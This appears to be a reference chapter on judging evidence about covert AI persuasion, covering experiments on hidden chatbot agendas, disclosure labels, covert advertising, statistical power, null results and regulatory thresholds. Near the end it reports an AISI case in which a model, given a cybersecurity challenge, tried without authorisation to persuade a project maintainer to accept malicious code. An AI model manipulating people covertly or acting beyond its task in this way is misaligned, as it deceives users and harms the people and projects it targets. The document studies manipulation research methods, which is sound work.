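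Hiding the intent seems to matter more than hiding the AI. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a chatbot with a hidden agenda moved people's beliefs by 15.3 points out of 100. When an interface exposed the chatbot's manipulation during the conversation, the shift was 3.3 points, a difference of about 12 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). But exposing a tactic also gives people a reason to reject the argument, so the loss of secrecy may not explain the whole difference.

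The British experiment with a statement of intent has a similar limitation, though its result was consistent. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that the statement's estimated effect was protective on all 60 policies. However, the researchers chose policies on which AI had already proved persuasive, and their method pulled the 60 estimates towards one another, so the result is weaker evidence than 60 separate successes would be.

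Researchers should also say which element was hidden and test whether people noticed it, using a measure sensitive enough to detect awareness. *AI Watchdog* (2026), an evaluation of tools that warn users about manipulative chatbots, let participants flag suspicious messages during the conversation and asked them afterwards to rate how strongly manipulative tactics had been present. The researchers separately recorded whether people followed the chatbot's steering, because someone can notice a trick and still fall for it. Flagging avoids relying on memory, but people who see a flag button also learn that there may be something to find.

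Finding manipulative language in a chatbot's messages does not show that the messages influenced anyone. Assuming that it does is the kind of error Vokey and Read call the fallacy that presence implies effectiveness. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) avoids this error. Its nine studies, with 10,101 people, separately measured how often a model used manipulative cues and how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed compared with a control group. Jaidka and Ahmed's analysis of the Reddit comments provides evidence only about the use of manipulative cues.

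If possible, the outcome should be a choice that requires people to give something up. Hackenburg and colleagues let participants donate part of a real bonus, which is better evidence than asking whether they felt generous. The timing of the choice also matters. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the professional canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

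Every result needs an effect size and a confidence interval. In the bookshop study, labels had no significant effect on persuasion, but the interval included a reduction of one third, so the result doesn't show that labels are useless.

People should also encounter the influence about as often as they would in ordinary life. For this reason, Chen and colleagues separate receiving a message from accepting it, and the eight-week experiment shows how much difference this can make. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on AI risks, warns that ethical concerns make realistic tests of manipulation difficult. The Reddit experiment shows what can happen when researchers put realism ahead of consent. A custom-built chatbot whose users have agreed to take part in research is a reasonable compromise.

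Another team should then repeat the result. The 50-point gap in the Lipton Ice experiment looked much less secure after two later attempts to replicate it. Replications need to be counted carefully, because two publications can report the same experiment. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes research on covert advertising that is apparently the same experiment Tang, Sun and colleagues reported in 2024, so the two publications probably count only once.

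Finally, readers should know who stands to gain. Herdağdelen and colleagues list their Anthropic affiliations on the paper about Anthropic's agent, so readers can take the connection into account. The Reddit draft named no authors, so readers couldn't check for such connections. Having something to gain doesn't make a finding false, and a company may deserve some credit for reporting an awkward result about its own product.

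### The cases side by side

| Standard | Vicary, 1957 | Self-help tapes, 1991 | Lipton Ice, 2006 | Reddit, 2025 | Bookshop, 2026 | Eight weeks, 2026 | Experts' AI agent, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public method and advance plan | Neither | Method | Method | Both | Both | Both | Both, but late plan |
| Fair control for the influence | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same influence, disclosed | No | No | No | No | Yes, weeks later | No | No |
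| Awareness measure | No | Blind labels instead | Weak | No | Partial | None in the abstract | Indirect |
| Real choice or outcome | Claimed | Test scores | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Effect size with interval | No | Can be estimated | Can be estimated | Yes | Yes | Can be estimated | Yes |
| Natural exposure | Claimed | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Independent repeat | Failed | Similar result | Failed or unclear | No | Related study | No | No |
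| Who ran it | The seller | Academics | Academics | Unnamed researchers | Academics | Academics | The agent's maker |

No case meets every standard, but some failures are worse than others, so adding up the entries would be a mistake. The Reddit study lacked a fair comparison with human commenters, which undermines its main claim. The eight-week experiment didn't test a disclosed version of its covert arguments, so we can't tell what the secrecy contributed, but its estimate of the arguments' effect still holds.

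The bookshop case has the strongest evidence overall. Its weakest point is how it measured awareness, so the evidence that the chatbot changed choices is much stronger than the evidence that hardly anyone noticed.

### How many people a test needs

The required number of people depends mainly on the size of the effect. For two equal groups, a standard approximation is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

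The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Because d is squared, an effect half as large requires four times as many people to detect.

| Effect to detect | d | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot persuasion in the bookshop, compared with placement | 0.74 | About 30 |
| One open political conversation | 0.36 | About 120 |
| Trappey's published estimate for subliminal advertising | 0.117 | About 1,140 |
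| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | About 13,600 |

Even with 425 people split equally between two groups, the largest experiments in Trappey's meta-analysis each had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.117. Those with 106 people had about a 9% chance. With 106 people, only a d of about 0.38 or more is statistically significant, so if the true effect was 0.117, any significant result would overstate it at least threefold. These experiments would produce roughly the same pattern of scattered successes and many failures whether the true effect was zero or 0.117.

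Measuring opinions beforehand reduces the number of people needed. If people's earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier ones cuts the required sample by 64%, from 13,600 to about 4,900. Testing the same people under both conditions, as Wei and colleagues did in their heart-rate experiment, can reduce it even more. The table's figures don't apply to that design, but with 24 people it could still reliably detect only fairly large differences, about 0.6 times the standard deviation of the individual changes.

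A study that relies on natural exposure needs many more participants. Suppose a chatbot's covert argument has an effect of 0.36 on anyone who raises a subject, but only one user in ten does. The average effect is then 0.036, so detecting it takes about 12,100 people in each group, a hundred times as many as before. If researchers use the logs to compare only the people who raised the subject, they need about 1,210 per group, of whom about 121 will have raised it.

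### When finding nothing is informative

A null result counts against an effect only if its confidence interval excludes the smallest effect that would matter. The interval for eight weeks of covert argument, roughly −0.05 to 0.12, excludes 0.2, conventionally considered a small effect, but just includes 0.117, which Trappey called negligible. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla therefore have good evidence against large covert effects over eight weeks, but much weaker evidence against tiny ones.

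Whether a small effect matters depends on the setting. A shop might ignore a shift of 1 percentage point, but a candidate in a close election would not. A study needs about 39,000 people in each group to detect a change from 50% to 51% in a yes-or-no answer if it doesn't adjust for people's earlier answers.

A null result is also more convincing if the same test detects a different effect. The word hidden in Vokey and Read's holiday slides did not affect how well people remembered the slides, but a two-day delay did, so the memory test could detect a difference. The ordinary commercials in the Indiana television test served as the same kind of check.

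*Just the Facts* tested whether warning people about the AI's persuasive aim made a difference, using a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were about 6.5 times as likely if the warning made no difference as under the alternative the researchers specified. That favours no difference, but the interval for the difference ran from −6.1 to 2.5 points, which is wide when the AI's whole effect on the warned group was about 9 points.

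These rules apply to awareness too. Shanks's pooled estimate of awareness was d = 0.16, although none of the individual experiments had detected any. A test that compares one group's average with chance needs about 300 people to detect that much awareness reliably, so when a test of 30 people detects none, the usual reason is that the test was too weak.

### Who should have to prove what

Some people would act before the evidence is complete. El-Sayed and colleagues argue for precaution partly because no human reviews most conversations with AI, so harm could go unseen. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a model that tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The model was supposed to be solving a cybersecurity challenge, and nobody had authorised the attempt.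 It seems reasonable to stop such behaviour without waiting for a replication, although AISI adds that such examples do not show how effective AI influence is.

Others worry about rules based on false claims, and the panic over backward messages supports their concern. According to Vokey and Read, Arkansas legislators passed a bill requiring warning stickers on records with backward messages, and California's legislature passed one that allowed people to sue the distributors. The experiments then found no sign that such messages affected anyone. In Trappey's version, legislators withdrew the pending bills after, and perhaps because of, the misleading headline about professors finding no satanic messages.

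Both sides need to consider how large the possible harm is and how likely it is. If a rule would cost €1 million and prevent a harm of €50 million, it is worth having if the probability of the harm exceeds 2%. But a rule can target the wrong mechanism. For example, a ban on invisible flashes would not stop a chatbot from making rival products sound dull. If the €1 million rule were aimed at the wrong mechanism and would prevent only a tenth of the harm, the probability would have to exceed 20%.

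This calculation is weak because anyone can justify a rule by imagining a large enough harm. The sceptics are right to want evidence that the mechanism works on people but, as the precautionary side argues, outsiders often can't get it because companies hold the logs and control the instructions. Requiring companies to preserve logs and let independent researchers run tests should therefore appeal to both sides, although this would need safeguards for users' privacy.

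### Thresholds for a headline, a product test and a ban

The following thresholds are this reference's own proposal, not an existing standard. They rise with the cost of being wrong.

One experiment with a fair control is enough for a headline if the headline describes what the experiment measured. A fair headline would be "AI sales talk raised choices of promoted books by 34 points in a test shop", not "AI secretly controls what you buy". Without a fair control, the story should present the claim as an allegation, even if it includes an exact percentage.

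For a product test, the company should have to show that its assistant does *not* steer people beyond an agreed limit, because the company has the users and can switch the promotion off. Suppose the limit is 5 percentage points and 20% of users would choose a promoted product anyway. If the assistant has no effect, a test with about 1,000 people in each group, which is small for a company with millions of users, would have an 80% chance of producing a confidence interval entirely below the limit. An outside auditor should choose the tasks, and fresh readers should try to pick out the promoted products from the conversations.

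The more harmless activity a ban would also prohibit, the more evidence it should need. Hiding a paid promotion from a customer has almost no honest use, so a ban on doing so needs no proof that the promotion works. A ban on a broader kind of persuasion, such as emotional appeals by chatbots, would need much more evidence because it would also stop a lot of harmless conversation. Before such a ban, at least two independent teams should have found that the persuasion affects choices that matter at a realistic level of exposure, and there should be evidence that disclosure is not enough. If waiting could allow severe and irreversible harm, less evidence could justify a temporary restriction, but it should have an expiry date and require companies to release the data needed to decide whether to renew it.
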